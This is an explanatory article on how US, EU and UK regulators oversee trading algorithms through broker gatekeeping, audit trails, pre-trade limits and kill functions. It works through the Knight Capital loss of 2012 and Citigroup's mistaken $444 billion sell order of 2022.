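# How securities regulators oversee trading algorithms they cannot inspect

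## How a trading algorithm reaches the market and what its regulator can see

Algorithmic trading uses computer programs to set the terms of orders for shares, bonds, futures and other financial instruments. Some programs choose what to buy or sell. Others work out when and at what price to carry out a person's decision. Most orders in large securities markets now come from such programs, but regulators seldom read their code. Instead, regulators make brokers responsible for the orders that pass through their connections, limit the orders firms may send, require tests, register and label algorithms, halt trading when prices move too far too fast, and punish violations afterwards.

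In the United States, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) regulates the markets in shares and share options, and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC) regulates futures and most other derivatives. The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), a private body under the SEC's supervision, writes and enforces rules for American brokers. The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA) drafts detailed rules for the European Union and coordinates the national authorities that supervise firms from day to day. The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) oversees market conduct in the United Kingdom, and the Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI) regulates the Indian markets.

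### What counts as a trading algorithm

MiFID II, the European Union's main law on securities markets, has applied since 2018, and the United Kingdom carried it over into its own rules. It defines algorithmic trading as trading in which a computer algorithm automatically determines individual parameters of an order, with limited or no human intervention. These parameters include whether to start the order, its timing, price or quantity, and how to manage it once it is in the market. The definition, which the FCA's *algorithmic trading* glossary entry repeats, excludes systems that only route orders, confirm them or process completed trades.

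ESMA's *Supervisory Briefing on Algorithmic Trading in the EU* (2026), a non-binding guide for national supervisors, applies the test to two borderline cases. A simple router, which only picks the exchange an order goes to, is not a trading algorithm, but a smart order router is one if it sets anything else about the order, for instance by splitting it into smaller pieces.

The other case depends on the trader's role. A program that flags an opportunity on a trader's screen stays outside the definition if the trader then composes and executes the order by hand. If the program fills in the price or the quantity and the trader only approves each order, the trading is algorithmic. Under the supplementary rule in Better Regulation's *Article 18 Algorithmic trading*, human intervention likewise counts as limited whenever an automated system makes decisions at any one stage of an order's life.

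The test is what a program does to an order, regardless of how the program works. A ten-line rule and a neural network both qualify, and so does a machine-learning model that only sends signals to the program handling the order. ESMA therefore regards professional trading without algorithms as the exception.

### The path of one order

Suppose a trading firm's program calculates that a company's shares are cheap and generates an instruction to buy 10,000 of them. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/589* (2017), known as RTS 6, is the detailed MiFID II rulebook for firms that use trading algorithms. It calls such a program an investment decision algorithm. A second program, an order execution algorithm, splits the instruction into, say, fifty orders of 200 shares each.

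The first evidence arises inside the firm. RTS 6 requires the firm to log every material change to its trading software. The log must show when the change was made, who made it, who approved it and what it altered. Many firms also keep an inventory of their algorithms. The FCA's *Multi-firm review of algorithmic trading controls* (2025) covered ten firms that trade with their own money and found that many inventories described each algorithm's intended behaviour, its owner and the markets on which it ran.

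Each of the fifty orders then goes through the firm's pre-trade controls, which automatically check things such as price and size. Many of the ten firms ran these checks on an internal server, so an order that failed them could not reach the exchange. Such an order is recorded only in the firm's own logs, which is one reason ESMA expects firms to count how often each control triggers.

Only members can send orders directly to a trading venue, meaning an exchange or other organised system that matches orders. Other firms use a member broker's connection, and the broker applies its own checks. In the United States, the SEC's market access rule, as quoted by FINRA (2021), requires that broker to maintain "a system of risk management controls and supervisory procedures". In Europe, the broker's checks must be separate from the client's, and only the broker may change the settings of its checks.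 The records from this step are the broker's written limits, its log of rejected orders and its record of the orders it passed on.

At the venue a matching engine, the program that pairs buyers with sellers, puts the order in a queue and executes it when a seller's price fits. The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2017/580* (2017), or RTS 24, prescribes what the venue must keep about every order. The list includes:

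- the member that submitted the order and the client behind it
- the person or algorithm responsible for the investment decision, and the one responsible for execution
- the time of each placement, change, cancellation, rejection and execution, with a sequence number for events that share the same instant
- a code that ties the order to any resulting trade.

The algorithm appears in this record as an algorithm ID, a string of up to fifty letters and digits. At Equiduct, a European trading venue, the order carries a shorter code instead, and members separately supply the key that links the code to the ID. The ID identifies the program but does not describe its logic. When several people and algorithms share in the execution, the member enters only the one it considers primarily responsible, so the others do not appear in that field.

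After the trade, the European firm reports the transaction to its national authority and again identifies the people and algorithms behind it. The venue keeps a fuller history of the order, including every change and cancellation, and provides it only when an authority asks. ESMA's *Final Report on RTS 22 on transaction data reporting and RTS 24* (2025) revisited these requirements and proposed no changes.

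The United States keeps order histories in a central database, the Consolidated Audit Trail. As the SEC's *Concept Release on Consolidated Audit Trail and Other Audit Trails* (2026) explains, brokers and exchanges each report the events they handle under their own order numbers. The operator links those numbers into a chain and gives the chain one identifier, so an investigator can follow an order from its origin through every broker to its execution or cancellation. The database took in 154 trillion events in 2024, more than ten times the yearly volume its designers expected in 2016.

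The main gain is a record of cancelled orders. An older American system, which regulators still use, holds only completed trades, so it is of little help against spoofing, in which a trader tries to mislead others by placing orders he intends to cancel before they trade. Surveillance programs at FINRA and the exchanges search order data for suspicious patterns. FINRA attributes more than 350,000 alerts and exceptions for potentially manipulative trading to one brokerage, CODA Markets.

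The American record still has gaps. Since January 2026 it has not had to hold customers' identities, so regulators can follow one customer across brokers using a code but must ask a broker for the name. The guidance in FINRA's *Consolidated Audit Trail* allows brokers' clocks to drift by up to 50 milliseconds, so two brokers' clocks can differ by a tenth of a second, long enough for a fast algorithm to place and cancel many orders. FINRA also lists brokers that left events out of their reports or missed the deadline for correcting errors. An order of the SEC (2026) lets the record's operators delete data more than three years old.

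In November 2026 the SEC proposed to take control of the store from the 29 exchanges and associations that now run it, and to pay for it with money from Congress. According to Legis1's *SEC Proposes Taking Control of Trade Data* (2026), firms would still report substantially the same data, and the public can comment until 25 January 2027.

### Why regulators seldom read the code

Supervisors can use these records to establish in detail what an algorithm did, but not why. The code might show why, though supervisors have several reasons not to examine it.

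One reason regulators cannot inspect the code is secrecy. A trading firm makes its money from its strategies, and a competitor who obtained the code could copy them or trade against them. Every extra copy, including one on a government server, is another place the code could leak from. The CFTC once planned to collect source code but abandoned the idea.

Firms also run a lot of code and revise it constantly. ESMA warns that a firm may claim to run thousands of separate strategies. Small recalibrations can add up to a material change that nobody has tested, and a firm may have stopped using a program by the time a supervisor finishes reading it.

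Few people have the skills to read a trading algorithm. An FCA review found that compliance staff at some firms had weaker technical knowledge, which limited their ability to challenge how the algorithms traded. Yet RTS 6 requires compliance staff to have sufficient knowledge of algorithmic trading and strategies, and to be in continuous contact with the firm's own experts. A public authority with many firms to cover is unlikely to do better. The FCA's published method for the review lists firms' self-assessments, validation reports and supporting documents, followed by a data request and meetings, but no examination of code. To secure improvements, the FCA relied partly on attestations, which are formal assurances from a firm, and used them with two firms. *Information on algorithmic trading controls* (2025), the FCA's reply to a request for information, reported no further data requests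 since the review ended.

Even a regulator who fully understood an algorithm's code would struggle to predict its behavior, which depends on orders from other traders' programs that the regulator has not seen. Two algorithms that are harmless alone can trigger harmful behavior in each other. *SEC report on algo trading highlights lack of joint oversight*, a trade-press article on a study by SEC staff, discusses two market disruptions for which investigators found no clear source.

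Learned models add another difficulty because their source code does not show when they will sell. ESMA notes that some firms now generate trading signals with reinforcement learning, neural networks and generative AI, and that conventional algorithms then act on these signals, often with no human involved. A neural network's source code sets out how to train it and how to combine its numbers, but the strategy depends on the values those numbers take during training. Retraining can therefore change the strategy without changing the code, so ESMA lists it among the changes after which a firm should consider testing again.

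A supervisor could not predict how an algorithm will behave among programs it has never encountered, or determine what a trained network has learned, even if legislators compelled disclosure and a larger budget allowed the regulator to hire more experts.

### Accountability and interpretability

Accountability means that an identifiable person or firm must explain, stop, repair and pay for what an algorithm does. Interpretability is the ability to understand from a system's inner workings why it acts as it does. Accountability does not necessarily require interpretability, though the two often occur together.

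An investment firm in the EU might rent an execution algorithm from a foreign software company that keeps the code to itself. If the algorithm sends a burst of badly priced orders, nobody at the firm may be able to explain why. On ESMA's reading of the rules, the firm is still solely responsible for compliance and cannot transfer that responsibility to the vendor by contract. The firm must also be able to suspend the algorithm without the vendor's consent. Such a case is plausible, since the FCA has found firms that lacked a good technical understanding of how their third-party algorithms were developed.

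A trading algorithm can also be easy to understand but have nobody accountable for it. An example is a short program that buys whenever a share rises above its ten-day average and trades through an account opened under a false name.

Accountability includes a duty to explain, and a firm can meet part of that duty without knowing why a model produced a particular number. It can establish which version of the program was running, who approved it, which limit failed and what it has changed since. European supervisors ask for somewhat more. ESMA expects a firm to keep an adequate understanding of algorithms it buys in, and it infers from RTS 6 that algorithms should be explainable and that the firm must be able to explain how AI affects their decisions. This makes interpretability a duty of the firm, and a firm that fails in it commits a further breach and gains no defence.

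### Five questions about any method of oversight

Regulators have tried many ways of governing programs they do not read, and the same five questions apply to each.

1. **Who must answer?** The candidates include the firm that runs the algorithm, the broker that passes on its orders, the vendor that wrote it and the customer who switched it on. A method is weak if each of them can point to another.

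2. **What is measured?** It may be the size of an order, the number of messages, the result of a test or the quality of a firm's paperwork. A cap on order size catches a slip of the keyboard and misses a manipulative pattern of small orders.

3. **Can it be stopped?** RTS 6 requires a kill function, a means of cancelling any or all of a firm's open orders at once, on every venue. For this to work the firm must know which algorithm, trader or client is behind each order. Cancelling orders does not undo trades that have already happened, so speed matters as much as the power to stop.

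4. **Can it be reconstructed?** Investigators need the sequence of orders, the version of the software and the name of the customer, and these often sit in different places.

5. **Does the method depend on understanding the algorithm?** A price limit works in the same way on any program. A test in a simulated market needs someone who can guess which conditions might cause trouble, and a charge of manipulation may require proof of what the algorithm was for.

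## The SEC market access rule and the Knight Capital loss of 2012

The SEC adopted Rule 15c3-5, the market access rule, in November 2010 to specify what a broker must do about the orders that pass through its connection to the market. In August 2012 Knight Capital, a broker that accounted for about a tenth of all trading in US-listed shares, lost more than $460 million on trades its software made by mistake in 45 minutes. Knight became the first firm the SEC punished under the rule.

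### Naked access

Every order on an exchange carries a code that identifies the member responsible for it. Before the rule, trading firms that were not members could send orders under a member broker's code. Some of these orders passed through the broker's computers first. Others went straight from the firm's computers to the exchange, sometimes without any checks by the broker. Traders called this unchecked access "naked" or "unfiltered" access.

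Clients wanted market access without the broker's checks because checking an order takes time, and a firm competing to be first to a price can lose the trade by a few millionths of a second. The broker earned fees for little work.

The broker was still responsible for the orders. Suppose a client with $5 million of capital ran a faulty program that bought $200 million of shares in a minute. The broker would have to settle the trades whether or not the client could pay, and it might not know about them until after they were made. If the broker could not pay either, the loss could spread to firms that had never dealt with the client.

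The SEC regarded brokers as gatekeepers to the markets. In the order that settled the Knight case, *In the Matter of Knight Capital Americas LLC* (2013), it said it had wanted brokers to control the risks of access "so as not to jeopardize their own financial condition", that of other traders or the stability of the financial system. The rule ended naked access by making brokers check orders before the orders reach the market. It covers orders that clients send under the broker's code, orders the broker handles for clients, and the broker's trading with its own money. Brokers had to comply from 14 July 2011, though the SEC gave them until 30 November for certain requirements.

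### What the rule requires

A broker with market access must "establish, document, and maintain" controls and supervisory procedures that are "reasonably designed" to manage the risks. It must keep a written description of them, which examiners can read. The rule sets no numerical limits, so a broker that serves pension funds and one that serves high-speed traders may choose very different ones, but each must be able to defend its choice.

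Two of the duties are financial. The broker must set a credit threshold for each client and a capital threshold for itself, and block orders that would exceed them. It must also check both single orders and bursts of orders for likely mistakes, and block any whose price or size is out of line or that seem to duplicate earlier ones.

The broker's controls must also block orders that fail legal conditions that apply before an order is sent. For example, before accepting a short sale, in which the seller sells borrowed shares, the broker must normally have reasonable grounds to believe that the shares can be borrowed in time. The controls must also block orders in securities that the client or the broker may not trade, and limit use of the trading systems to people and accounts that the broker has approved. The broker's surveillance staff must receive a report of each execution immediately,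 so that they can look for manipulation and other violations.

The broker must keep all these controls under its "direct and exclusive control". A client cannot set its own limits, and a broker cannot satisfy the rule by accepting a client's promise to run its own checks. The one exception is when the client is itself a registered broker and knows the final customer better. The two firms can then agree in writing that the client will run some of the legal checks. The broker that provides the access must still run the financial checks itself, and it remains responsible for all the checks.

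Finally, the broker must review the effectiveness of its controls at least once a year. Its chief executive must certify annually that they comply with the rule, so a senior person vouches by name for systems that he or she may never have examined.

### How a capital threshold stops a run of orders

Suppose a small broker sets a $10 million capital threshold for its own trading. One of its programs should buy 200 shares at $50 and stop, but a fault makes it repeat the order 100 times a second. Each order is worth $10,000, so it passes a check on the size of single orders.

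The threshold applies to the total value of the orders sent. Before releasing an order, the broker's system adds the order's value to that total. The first 1,000 orders bring the total to exactly $10 million. The system starts rejecting orders with the 1,001st, about ten seconds after the fault began. If the broker then sells the shares for 2% less than it paid, it loses $200,000.

The result is worse if the system counts only completed trades. If sellers fill 40% of the orders at once and the rest wait in the exchange's queue, the system counts only $4 million after 1,000 orders. The count reaches $10 million after 2,500 orders, when the broker has sent out $25 million of orders and the remaining $15 million may still be filled. A threshold therefore has to account for open orders.

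Neither version of the system needs information about why the program is repeating itself, so both would treat a typing error, a neural network and a deliberate fraud the same way.

### Knight's 45 minutes

The fault at Knight was in SMARS, a high-speed router that split customers' orders, which Knight called parent orders, into smaller child orders for the exchanges. The router had once contained a function named Power Peg. A counter added up the shares as the exchanges filled the child orders and stopped Power Peg once the parent order was complete.

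Knight stopped using Power Peg in 2003 but left the code on its servers. In 2005 the firm moved the counter to another part of the program and did not test whether Power Peg still worked without it. From then on, if anything switched Power Peg on, it would keep sending orders because it had no instruction to stop.

In the summer of 2012 Knight was preparing for a New York Stock Exchange program for retail investors' orders, due to open on 1 August. Its programmers wrote new code to replace an old function called Power Peg. To activate the new code, they reused Power Peg's flag, a yes-or-no setting attached to an order. Knight began installing the code in stages on 27 July, but a technician failed to install it on one of the eight servers. No second technician checked the work, and Knight had no written procedure requiring such a check.

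On the morning of the loss, between about 8:01 and the market open at 9:30, an internal system sent Knight's staff 97 automatic e-mails that mentioned SMARS and the error "Power Peg disabled". These e-mails were a warning, but Knight had not designed them as alerts, and its staff generally did not read them.

Seven servers handled the new retail orders correctly, but on the eighth, the reused flag activated Power Peg, which sent child orders continuously. Another part of Knight's system recorded that customers' orders were complete but did not pass this information to the router.

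Knight's technicians looked for the fault while the router was still trading. In one attempt to fix it, they removed the new code from the seven working servers. Those servers still contained Power Peg, so they began to malfunction too.

The router turned 212 small customer orders into more than 4 million executions in 154 stocks, covering more than 397 million shares, in about 45 minutes. Knight ended up with a net $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy in 80 of the stocks, and had sold a net $3.15 billion of shares it did not own in the other 74. In 37 stocks, Knight accounted for more than half of the trading while the price moved by more than 10%. As a result, some other traders got worse prices and others got better ones.

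The average execution was for about 100 shares. A cap on single-order size would probably not have stopped most of this trading, so Knight's protection depended on controls that applied to the orders as a group.

### The duties that failed

Knight checked orders for mistakes mainly before they entered the router. It had no adequate control at the point where child orders left for the market, and nothing compared the orders leaving the router with those that had entered it. A limit stopped the router from pricing orders more than 9.5% away from the best price in the market, but it did not apply to orders that arrived before the opening for the opening auction, as the 212 orders did.

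Knight had no capital threshold in place. The unwanted shares accumulated in an account called the "33 Account", which had a $2 million limit, but Knight had not connected that limit to any system that could block orders. Staff followed positions on a monitoring screen that gave no automatic alerts, did not display the limits, and ran late on busy days. Senior staff noticed the large position when the market opened, but because the account mixed trades from several sources, they could not quickly tell where the shares were coming from.

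One of Knight's trading groups had strategies that shut down automatically when their profit or loss went beyond a limit, but the firm had not applied a similar stop to its total exposure.

The SEC also criticized Knight's written description of its controls, which initially left out the Electronic Trading Group, a major source of the firm's orders. The description omitted another desk until July 2012, even though that desk had mistakenly used leftover test data to quote prices in the live market in October 2011 and lost nearly $7.5 million on the resulting trades. Knight fixed that problem but did not check whether its other systems could send mistaken orders.

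In March 2012 Knight's chief executive certified that the firm had "processes" to comply with the rule, but the rule required him to certify that the firm's controls did comply. The SEC accepted that this was a drafting error and that he believed he had certified compliance, but it still counted the certificate as a violation.

The SEC reached these findings by comparing the duties listed in the rule with Knight's systems and documents. It did not have to prove bad intent or decide whether Knight's trading was clever, fair or profitable. A violation is "willful" under this part of the law if the firm knew what it was doing, even if it did not know that it was breaking a rule.

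The SEC did explain the fault in the code, which took some understanding of the program. It could do so because Power Peg followed fixed instructions and Knight's staff could trace its history. But the central charges did not depend on that explanation. Knight would have lacked a functioning capital threshold even if nobody had discovered why the router went wrong. The SEC could bring the same charge against a firm whose program no one could explain, including one that gave its orders to an AI agent.

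Knight settled without admitting or denying the findings. It paid a $12 million penalty and had to hire an independent consultant, whom it could not dismiss without SEC staff approval. The consultant was to examine how Knight developed and installed software, limited its capital exposure and responded to incidents. Knight then had to carry out the consultant's recommendations, though it could dispute them through a set procedure, and the consultant had to certify the result. The penalty went to the US Treasury, so traders who had received worse prices got nothing from the settlement.

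The SEC (2013) described the case as its first enforcement action under the rule. In *Knight Capital Settles Rule 15c3-5 Violations with SEC, Agrees to Pay $12 Million*, the law firm WilmerHale noted that the findings were specific to Knight but advised brokers to reconsider their own controls and certificates in light of them. The controls it drew from the order included a means of halting a system when its own behavior becomes abnormal.

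### Did the rule fail?

The rule had been in force for more than a year when Knight lost its money, so critics can fairly question its usefulness. Knight had written procedures, periodic reviews and a signed certificate, but none of them prevented the kind of accident the rule was meant to prevent.

Knight had not done what the rule required, and a rough calculation shows how much difference a working threshold might have made. Knight's final long and short positions totaled about $6.65 billion, an average of about $2.5 million for every second of the 45 minutes. At that pace, the router would have reached the 33 Account's $2 million limit within a second. Even a generous limit of $500 million for the whole firm would have stopped it in less than four minutes. If the loss had shrunk in proportion, it would have been about $35 million. The real figures would differ, because the router did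 not trade at an even pace and a smaller position would have been easier to sell. But the order of magnitude suggests that with the required control, the loss would still have been large but would not have threatened the firm's survival.

This reply does not fully answer the criticism. The rule lets the broker judge whether its controls are adequate, and Knight's staff had judged that they were. Their first assessment mostly listed the existing controls and confirmed that they worked as intended, without considering what would happen if the router itself malfunctioned. A firm that overlooks a danger when it builds its systems can easily overlook it again when it reviews them, and a chief executive who relies on that review will sign the certification in good faith. The SEC published its findings more than fourteen months after the loss.

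The rule was also meant to ensure that someone would be liable. Lawyers call this gatekeeper liability, in which the law holds one party responsible for harm because it controls the access others could use to cause it. Brokers suit this role because they are licensed and easy to find, have capital, and can refuse orders. A client may be a small foreign company with little money and a program that its own staff do not fully understand. If the broker is liable for its clients' orders, the regulator does not need to examine every client, and the broker has a reason to turn away those it cannot control.

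By this standard, the rule worked in Knight's case. No one disputed which firm had to explain the trades, repair the systems and pay. Knight could not excuse itself by blaming the technician, the age of the code or the customers whose orders triggered it.

Knight is a weak test of gatekeeper liability because the gatekeeper and the owner of the faulty program were the same firm. Knight bore the trading loss itself, which was 38 times the SEC's penalty. The loss pushed the firm to the edge of bankruptcy, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Knight Capital’s massive trading error results in $12-million SEC fine* (2013), and in July 2013 Knight's parent company combined with a rival, GETCO. Any broker that trades with its own money has this reason to be careful, with or without a rule. The rule matters more when a broker earns fees from a client's orders and much of the harm would fall on other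 people. Such a broker may lose business by setting strict limits, and loose limits do it no harm until something goes wrong.

### Enforcement since Knight

Later cases come closer to that situation. The SEC used the rule against Liquidnet, which runs a private trading system for large investors. The charges included failing to set correct credit caps, according to Global Relay's *SEC fines ATS operator over Market Access Rule, Reg ATS violations*. Regulators can bring this kind of charge without a runaway algorithm, so they can act on a defective limit before it causes a loss.

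They can also act on a limit that exists but is too loose to be useful. FindKnowDo's *Broker-Dealer Settles Nasdaq Texas Charges for Market-Access Control Failures* describes an unnamed broker whose volume control let through orders of up to 500% of a share's average daily trading volume. The broker later cut the limit to 30%. For shares costing more than $50, its price control allowed orders to stray 5% from the market, although the exchange's guideline for a clearly erroneous trade was 3%. The broker had no reasonable explanation for the difference. It also had no system for reviewing cases where its traders overrode a soft block, a warning that does not stop the order outright.

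The broker's predecessor had settled charges over some of the same faults with four regulatory bodies in September 2023. It told them that it had fixed the problems or was doing so, but the problems remained. The new settlement cost the broker $85,000, or $225,000 including a related case. A firm that faces fines of that size for leaving a known fault in place may reasonably treat them as a business expense. Regulators could easily identify and charge the gatekeeper in this case, but it still did not repair its controls.

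FINRA's examiners keep finding similar weaknesses. Global Relay's *FINRA releases 2025 Regulatory Oversight Report* lists firms that had not set order limits or capital thresholds, the rule's most basic requirements, and firms that relied too much on outside vendors. According to FindKnowDo's *FINRA Highlights Compliance Focus for 2026*, FINRA criticized unreasonable thresholds in the following year's report, along with firms that had not documented why theirs were reasonable. The rule can fit very different brokers because they choose their own figures, but this also leaves examiners arguing about whether each figure makes sense.

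Manipulation by clients is harder for a broker to control than mistakes are. In September 2026 Nasdaq announced a penalty against TD Arranged Services, formerly ATM Execution, for weak monitoring between December 2021 and December 2024. The charges were based on Nasdaq's supervision rules, not the market access rule, but they concerned the same gatekeeping role. Nikolova (2026) reports in *Nasdaq fines TD Arranged Services for alleged rule violations* that foreign brokers had sent orders through omnibus accounts, which each pool several customers' trades. The firm's systems were not reasonably designed to detect spoofing, coordinated trading and other suspicious patterns in those accounts.

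A credit threshold works as well on an omnibus account as on any other, since it needs only the total. Surveillance is harder because mixing customers' orders can hide a pattern that would be obvious in one customer's orders alone. Each additional broker between the customer and the exchange makes such patterns harder to detect. TD Arranged Services paid a total of $150,000 to settle with Nasdaq, FINRA and ten other exchanges. The settlements covered three years in which it may have let manipulative trading through.

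## Pre-trade limits and Citigroup's mistaken sale of 2022

RTS 6 is more specific than the American market access rule because it names the limits a firm must place on its orders, though the firm still chooses the numbers. On the morning of 2 May 2022, a trader at Citigroup Global Markets Limited, the American bank's London trading firm, meant to sell $58 million of shares but entered an order to sell $444 billion. British regulators then had to judge how well the firm had used its order limits.

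### Five limits on every order

Article 15 of the European Commission's RTS 6 requires a firm to apply five automatic controls to its orders in every financial instrument. Suppose a share trades at €50 and a firm's algorithm normally buys or sells up to 20,000 shares at a time.

- A price collar blocks or cancels orders priced outside a set range. With a collar of 5%, an order to buy at €55 does not leave the firm. The firm must apply the collar both to each order and over a period of time, which makes it harder for a program to move far from the market in small steps.
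- A maximum order value caps the money in one order. A cap of €2 million stops an order for 50,000 of these shares, which would cost €2.5 million.
- A maximum order volume caps the number of shares. It matters most for cheap ones. Five million shares at €0.20 cost only €1 million, but that may be more shares than the whole market trades in a day.
- A message limit caps the number of new orders, changes and cancellations that the firm sends. A program that keeps placing and cancelling the same order can break this limit without ever trading.
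- A throttle on repeated execution counts how often a strategy has run. At a set number the system switches itself off, and it stays off until a designated member of staff turns it back on.

As soon as the firm sends an order, it must include the order in these calculations. It must also set broader limits on its possible losses, based on its capital, strategy and experience, and block orders that could breach those limits.

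An accident at Citigroup in May 2021 shows why a firm needs a control on repeated orders. The Prudential Regulation Authority, the part of the Bank of England that supervises the financial soundness of banks and large investment firms, described it in its *Final Notice* (2024). Four months earlier, technicians had switched off a check in the firm's order router because another system already performed it. A software bug then also disabled the router's control on duplicate orders. In May the router began sending orders for one share at about 600 a second. A working limit of 1,000 repeats would have stopped it in under two seconds, but it generated 1,066,493 orders before staff stopped it. The exchange noticed before the firm did, because the control that should have alerted the firm was off.

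The FCA's *Article 20 Pre-trade and post-trade controls* requires trading venues to provide a second layer of protection by running their own price collars and caps on order value and volume. These can stop a single outsized order, but they are little help when a firm's algorithm has already split a huge order into small pieces, because the venue receives only the pieces.

### The kill function

A firm uses the kill function required by Article 12 of RTS 6 to cancel orders already waiting at a venue. The firm must be able to identify which orders belong to each algorithm, trader or client, since otherwise it could stop one faulty algorithm only by cancelling every order.

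The firm's compliance staff must at all times either have access to the kill function or be able to reach someone who does. The firm also needs a policy on when to use it, because cancelling orders can itself do harm. If a firm has bought shares and is halfway through selling futures to offset the risk, cancelling the rest of the sale leaves it exposed to a fall in the shares.

### Choosing the number

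ESMA expects a firm to set its limits according to the kind of trading it does, how much risk it accepts, the venues it uses, and which instruments it trades, including how easily and at what prices they trade. In practice the firm looks for a number above nearly all its genuine orders and below the mistakes it most fears, but some mistaken orders are no larger than genuine ones. In the example above, a cap of 40,000 shares stops a trader who turns an order for 20,000 shares into 200,000 by adding a zero, but not one who turns 3,000 into 30,000.

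Although a loose limit lets mistakes through, a tight one can cause losses by blocking genuine trades. In May 2018 a client asked Citigroup to buy and sell the same 3,516,027 shares at an exchange's closing price, to move the holding from another bank. The two orders should have offset each other. Each exceeded the exchange's €20 million limit on single orders, so the exchange rejected both. Citigroup's staff saw only the rejected purchase at first. They hurriedly split it in two to get around the limit, and got 2 million shares into the closing auction before it ended. Without a matching sale, the purchase pushed up the price, and the firm lost $2.7 million when the price fell back the next morning.

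Traders who see many false warnings have little reason to read the next one carefully. In November 2020, a trader on the desk that later made the 2022 mistake dismissed a pop-up about price limits. The warning was accurate, but the trader said the desk often received it because of data problems.

Markets also change after a firm has set its limits. A Citigroup control suspended an order once the share's price had moved 5% since the order arrived. In March 2020, when the pandemic made prices swing widely, staff raised the threshold to 15% so that the control would not stop ordinary trading, and nobody reviewed it again for more than two years.

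The people a limit restrains may also be able to change it. Between January 2020 and February 2021, Citigroup's equity derivatives traders made about 985 changes to the maximum size in a system that quotes prices to clients, without the approval that the firm's policy required. They did not know they needed it.

### The $444 billion basket

On 2 May 2022 a client wanted to sell 24,800 futures contracts on a world share index. The deal would expose Citigroup to a fall in share prices, so one of its traders set out to offset part of that risk by selling a basket of European shares, starting with $58 million worth. A spreadsheet tool for building such baskets was unavailable, so the trader entered the order directly in the firm's order management system.

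According to the FCA's *Final Notice* (2024), the system had one field for the value of a basket and another for the number of index units. The trader typed 58 million into the field for units. Each unit was worth more than $7,600, so the system created 349 orders in 13 countries with a total value of $444 billion.

The trader then missed the mistake because a price was missing. The trader checked a field that normally showed the basket's value, but its data feed was down and the system had filled in a price of minus 1. The system multiplied this by 58 million units and showed minus 58,000,000, which looked like the intended sale. Other fields on the screen showed the true value, but the trader did not check them.

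At 08:56 a pop-up listed 711 warnings, of which only the first 18 were visible without scrolling. The Prudential Regulation Authority counted 65 about hard blocks, which a trader cannot override, and the rest concerned soft blocks. The hard blocks cancelled 58 orders worth $248 billion. The trader overrode all the soft blocks at once without reading the whole list, then clicked "OK" in a final box that showed the value of the remaining orders as about $196 billion.

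Those 291 orders went to CitiSmart, the firm's algorithmic trading system. It rejected seven of them, worth $7 billion, because data were missing or markets were closed for a public holiday. In its summary of the case, the FCA includes these seven orders in the $255 billion it says controls blocked, although their size was not the reason CitiSmart rejected them.

The other 284 orders, worth $189 billion, reached an algorithm that spreads a sale over the day in line with the market's usual trading volume. The algorithm worked as Citigroup expected. It sent the orders out in small pieces, which hid their full size from the market and gave the firm some time to react.

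While the algorithm was selling, four controls in CitiSmart suspended 242 orders worth $163 billion. The other 42, worth $24.6 billion, remained active. At 09:07 the trader checked a risk screen, expecting to see a long position of $1.075 billion. It showed a short position of $800 million, which was growing quickly. After several attempts, the trader cancelled the basket at 09:10:30, nearly 14 minutes after the algorithm had started.

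Citigroup sold $1.4 billion of shares, about 24 times what the trader intended, and lost $48 million. An index of European shares outside the United Kingdom fell just over 4% within five minutes of the first sales.

### Where each control acted

The table follows the basket from the order screen to the market.

| Control | Setting on 2 May 2022 | Effect |
|---|---|---|
| Hard cap on the whole basket | None in London; $4 billion in New York | Would have cancelled the whole basket |
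| Hard cap on each order as a share of average daily volume | None for orders sent to CitiSmart's algorithms; 95% for orders sent directly to the market | Would have cancelled every order |
| Hard caps on each order's value and volume | $2 billion; 200 million shares | Cancelled 58 orders worth $248 billion |
| Soft blocks | $100 million for the basket; $50 million or 30% of daily volume for each order | The trader overrode them |
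| Alert for large orders entering CitiSmart | $25 million | Produced 284 alerts, which nobody escalated |
| Suspension after a price move | 15% | Suspended 8 orders worth $2.4 billion |
| All four suspension controls, including the price control | Various | Suspended 242 orders worth $163 billion |
| Cancellation by the trader | Manual | Stopped the remaining sales after $1.4 billion |

The FCA regarded the lack of a cap on the whole basket as the most serious gap. Citigroup's New York desk had used one since May 2013, but the firm had not extended it to London. The cap on single orders did not limit the basket's total value. A basket of 349 orders of just under $2 billion each, worth almost $700 billion in total, could have passed it.

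A basket cap also needs a reliable value to check. The soft cap triggered, but it displayed only "Due to lack of market data, Wave notional cannot be found", where "wave notional" means the basket's total value. The FCA still concluded that a hard cap would have cancelled all the orders. The final box supports this conclusion because it showed a total for the remaining orders even though the index price was missing.

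Even New York's cap was nearly 70 times the value of the intended basket. If the trader had typed one zero too many, the basket would have been worth $580 million, still below the cap. The main protection against that smaller and more likely mistake would have been the soft block at $100 million, which depended on a trader reading the warning.

Citigroup cut its cap on single orders to $250 million within days and soon added the two missing hard caps. It also returned the price control to 5%, a setting that would have suspended more of the orders and reduced the amount sold.

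Message limits are meant mainly to stop runaway programs, but they also helped against an oversized order. The system produced 234 alerts about orders suspended because of their message rate, so these limits probably caused most of the suspensions.

People responded much more slowly than the software. CitiSmart issued its 284 alerts about large orders within six seconds. The team that normally watched for them was on scheduled leave. The covering desk was answering clients' questions about the falling market and searching newswires for the cause, unaware that its own firm was selling. Another team's monitoring system filtered out 226 of the 234 message-rate alerts. This team e-mailed the covering desk at 09:31, about 20 minutes after the trader had cancelled the basket, and followed up four hours later when nobody replied.

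### Who paid, and for what

In May 2024 the FCA fined the London firm £27,766,200 and the Prudential Regulation Authority fined it £33,880,000, a total of £61,646,200. Both fines include a 30% discount for settling. In the same month the German regulator, BaFin, fined a sister company €12,975,000 for lacking effective trading limits and controls against mistaken orders (*Citigroup Global Markets Europe AG*, 2024). Unlike Knight Capital, whose trading loss was many times its fine, Citigroup was fined more in Britain alone than the $48 million it lost.

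The FCA based the fine on the revenue of the London desks that used the order system. It counted revenue from May 2013, when the New York desk received its basket cap, so the fine reflected the nine years in which London lacked a control that New York already had. This revenue came to £480.8 million. The FCA took 15% of it for the seriousness of the failure, then reduced the result by 45% for mitigating factors, net of aggravating ones, before applying the discount.

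The Prudential Regulation Authority gave weight to earlier warnings. In August 2020 it had written to firms about the importance of hard and soft blocks on large trades. That month, Citigroup's internal auditors reported that nobody in its European share-trading business was checking whether traders had good reasons for overriding soft blocks. The firm had fixed many other faults by May 2022, but its trader could still dismiss hundreds of warnings with one click.

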